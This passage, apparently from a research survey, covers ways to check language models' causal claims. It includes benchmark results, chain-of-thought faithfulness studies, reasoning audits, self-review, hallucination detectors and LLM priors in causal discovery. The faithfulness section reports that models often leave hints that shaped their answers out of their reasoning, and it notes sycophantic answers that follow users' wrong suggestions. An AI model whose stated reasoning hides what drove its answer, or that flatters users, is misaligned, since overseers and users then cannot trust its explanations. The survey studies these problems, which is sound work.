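| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
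| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% | 87% |

GPT-4o was an unreliable judge. It accepted only 66% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers, although 88% matched the answer key exactly, so it wrongly rejected at least 22% of all the answers.

For the last column, a program checked only the model's own graph and formula, not the answer key, for errors such as holding a mediator fixed. It then reported any errors to the model and prompted it to try again. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come simply from asking twice. The check takes milliseconds, but someone first has to turn the answer into a formula, which is much easier for CLadder's standardized questions than for ordinary advice about dogs.

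### Does written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions: the reasoning must determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning must change the answer. Convincing reasoning can fail all three, because a model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it.

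*Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that tested whether a model's answer depended on its stated reasoning. They cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then checked whether the answer changed. Other experiments put a hint in the prompt and checked whether the model mentioned it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and others, which found that when reasoning models used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. For example, a user's remark that their doctor recommends dogs could decide the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

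Mistakes in the reasoning aren't a reliable sign of a wrong answer either. In the traces that *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer.

There is less evidence from causal tasks, but it supports the same conclusion. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) describes a "trace-output gap", where, for example, a model correctly writes that severity confounds a relationship but then labels the causal claim valid. This happened especially when the user had suggested the wrong answer.

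Chang's remedy is a second model that checks whether the answer follows from the reasoning, without seeing the correct answer. If it doesn't follow, the first model has to try again, up to a set limit. Frontier models averaged 1.8 retries per question, and each retry requires two model calls. GPT-5.2 had answered "conditional" to 92% of the counterfactual questions, and the audit helped it give definite answers more often. But on retries the model was also told to be highly sceptical and ignore the user's hints, so the audit may not account for all of the change.

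The audit is designed to pass reasoning that is wrong but consistent. If a model writes that dogs calm people and that calm people have lower blood pressure, it follows that dogs lower blood pressure, so the answer "yes" passes even if the first step is false.

A model's internal state may also contain information that its answer lacks. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect causal direction in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe detected every direct link in one test even without causal verbs, and it stayed correct when the text added "a causes b" against the stated evidence. The model's yes-or-no answers often did not reflect this information. An older set of questions couldn't separate a direct link from a common cause, so the paper added stricter tests. The method requires access to the model's internals,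 which users of closed models don't have.

### Asking the model to reconsider

The simplest check is to ask the model to review its answer. In the business scenarios of *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a one-sentence request to reconsider restored caution in most responses. But caution was always the right response because every scenario lacked the evidence for a causal claim, so the experiment can't show whether the same request would also make models' answers more cautious when a claim is well supported.

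Chang found that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims about associations even without a request to reconsider. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that when users challenged models, the models gave in more often if their original answer was wrong, but they also abandoned some right answers. Writing out their reasoning made models less likely to abandon their answers, especially right ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models with enough room to reason corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

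Whether a review helps depends on how often the model was right before it. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A review that fixes 40% of the wrong answers and overturns 10% of the right ones makes eight corrections and eight new errors, so accuracy doesn't change. The reviewer's new argument therefore matters more than its verdict. If the model changes its answer about dogs and mentions that keen walkers may choose to own them, the user can check whether that's true.

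### Hallucination detectors with "causal" in the name

Some tools use causal methods to detect errors of any kind, rather than false causal claims in particular. *CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that treats the words in a response as points in a graph and connects them according to the strength of the model's attention from one to another. It estimates which connections matter by calculating how small changes to them would affect the detector. A classifier then labels the response as factual or hallucinated.

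They tested it on Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B with datasets of general knowledge, science and other questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, usually slightly above the best earlier detector's. On TruthfulQA, for example, it raised the AUROC from 0.839 to 0.868 for Qwen2 but only from 0.8803 to 0.8805 for Llama 2.

None of these tests focused on causal claims. A detector trained to recognize a wrong capital city may fail to detect when a true correlation is presented as a cause. It also needs labelled examples and access to the model's internal activity.

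### Should model judgments help to build causal graphs?

Causal discovery means working out a causal graph, usually from data. Kumar and colleagues conclude that model judgments are best used there as soft priors, meaning initial beliefs that the data can overrule. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes combining the judgments of many people and possibly language models, giving more weight to reliable contributors, and treating uncertain contributions as evidence rather than fixed rules.

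Bayes' rule shows why the strength of the prior matters. The odds of a link after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the data fit a graph with the link than one without it. Suppose the data on dogs are 100 times as probable without a direct link:

| Probability of the link before the data | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 100 | 1.5% |
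| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 100 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 999 to 100 | 91% |

A program that took a token probability of 0.999 for a false link at face value would keep the link despite strong contrary evidence. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) limits the strength of its priors so that the data can still remove a suggested link. *PRCD-MAP* (2026) learns from the data how much to trust its priors. Compared with using no prior, it raised the AUROC for finding links by 0.067 on air quality data and 0.089 on medical data. On traffic data, the variables were anonymous and gave a language model no information to use, so the researchers used statistical priors instead, and the result hardly changed.

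Beliefs about which links are absent can also help. When Srivastava and colleagues gave a standard algorithm the links known to be absent from a traffic dataset, its precision rose without loss of recall. Inferring the absent links from a model's answers helped less consistently.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* that model judgments should not be used to decide whether a causal link exists or which direction it runs, even as soft priors. One of their arguments is that language models predict each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph explains each variable by its direct causes alone. This difference shows that the training objective isn't causal, but a model could still have learned true causal statements from its training text.

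They also object to adding a score from a model's judgments to a score from the data, because the two may be on different scales. But if both scores are well-defined probabilities, adding their logarithms is Bayes' rule. The objection is strong when the "probability" is an arbitrary score or a badly calibrated confidence, as it often is. Wu and colleagues also show that putting correct causal knowledge in the prompt can inflate a method's results, which may explain some of the successes other researchers report.

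The case against priors is strongest where the data can't settle the direction of a link. The invented data are equally probable whether dog ownership causes walking or walking causes dog ownership, so a prior of 80% for one direction would stay at 80% however many records were added. Even a weak prior therefore decides the answer. Using a language model to choose such directions is still tempting, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) does this. A graph made this way should at least mark which directions depend only on the model, so that readers don't mistake them for findings from the data.

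Wu and colleagues would let models help only with the search for a good graph. *CauScientist* (2026) shows how this could work. A model proposes adding, deleting or reversing links, and a program tests whether each change makes the data more probable. The model's proposals still affect which graph the program finds, because a large set of variables has too many possible graphs to check them all. But a false link has to fit the data before it enters the graph, which is a much better safeguard than the model's confidence.

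### The checks compared

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across prompts or models | Unstable guesses | Errors that the prompts or models share | One question per prompt or model |
| Reversed question | Contradictions and claims that run both ways | False links asserted consistently | One to nine extra questions |
| Mediator or common cause | Indirect links called direct, possible confounding | Variables the model doesn't mention | One or two questions, plus subject knowledge |
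| Published studies | Invented references, claims without evidence | Bias in the literature | Searching and reading |
| Test against data | Links that conflict with the data | Directions the data leave open, some hidden confounding | Suitable data and statistical skill |
| Causal solver | Formulas that don't follow from the graph | A wrong graph | Milliseconds, after someone formalizes the answer |
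| Audit of the reasoning | Answers that contradict the reasoning | Consistent errors, unmentioned influences | About two retries per question, with two model calls each |
| Second review by the model | Doubts it left out at first | Errors it repeats, and it may abandon right answers | One question |
| General hallucination detector | Some factual errors | Unknown for causal claims | Labelled examples and access to the model's internals |
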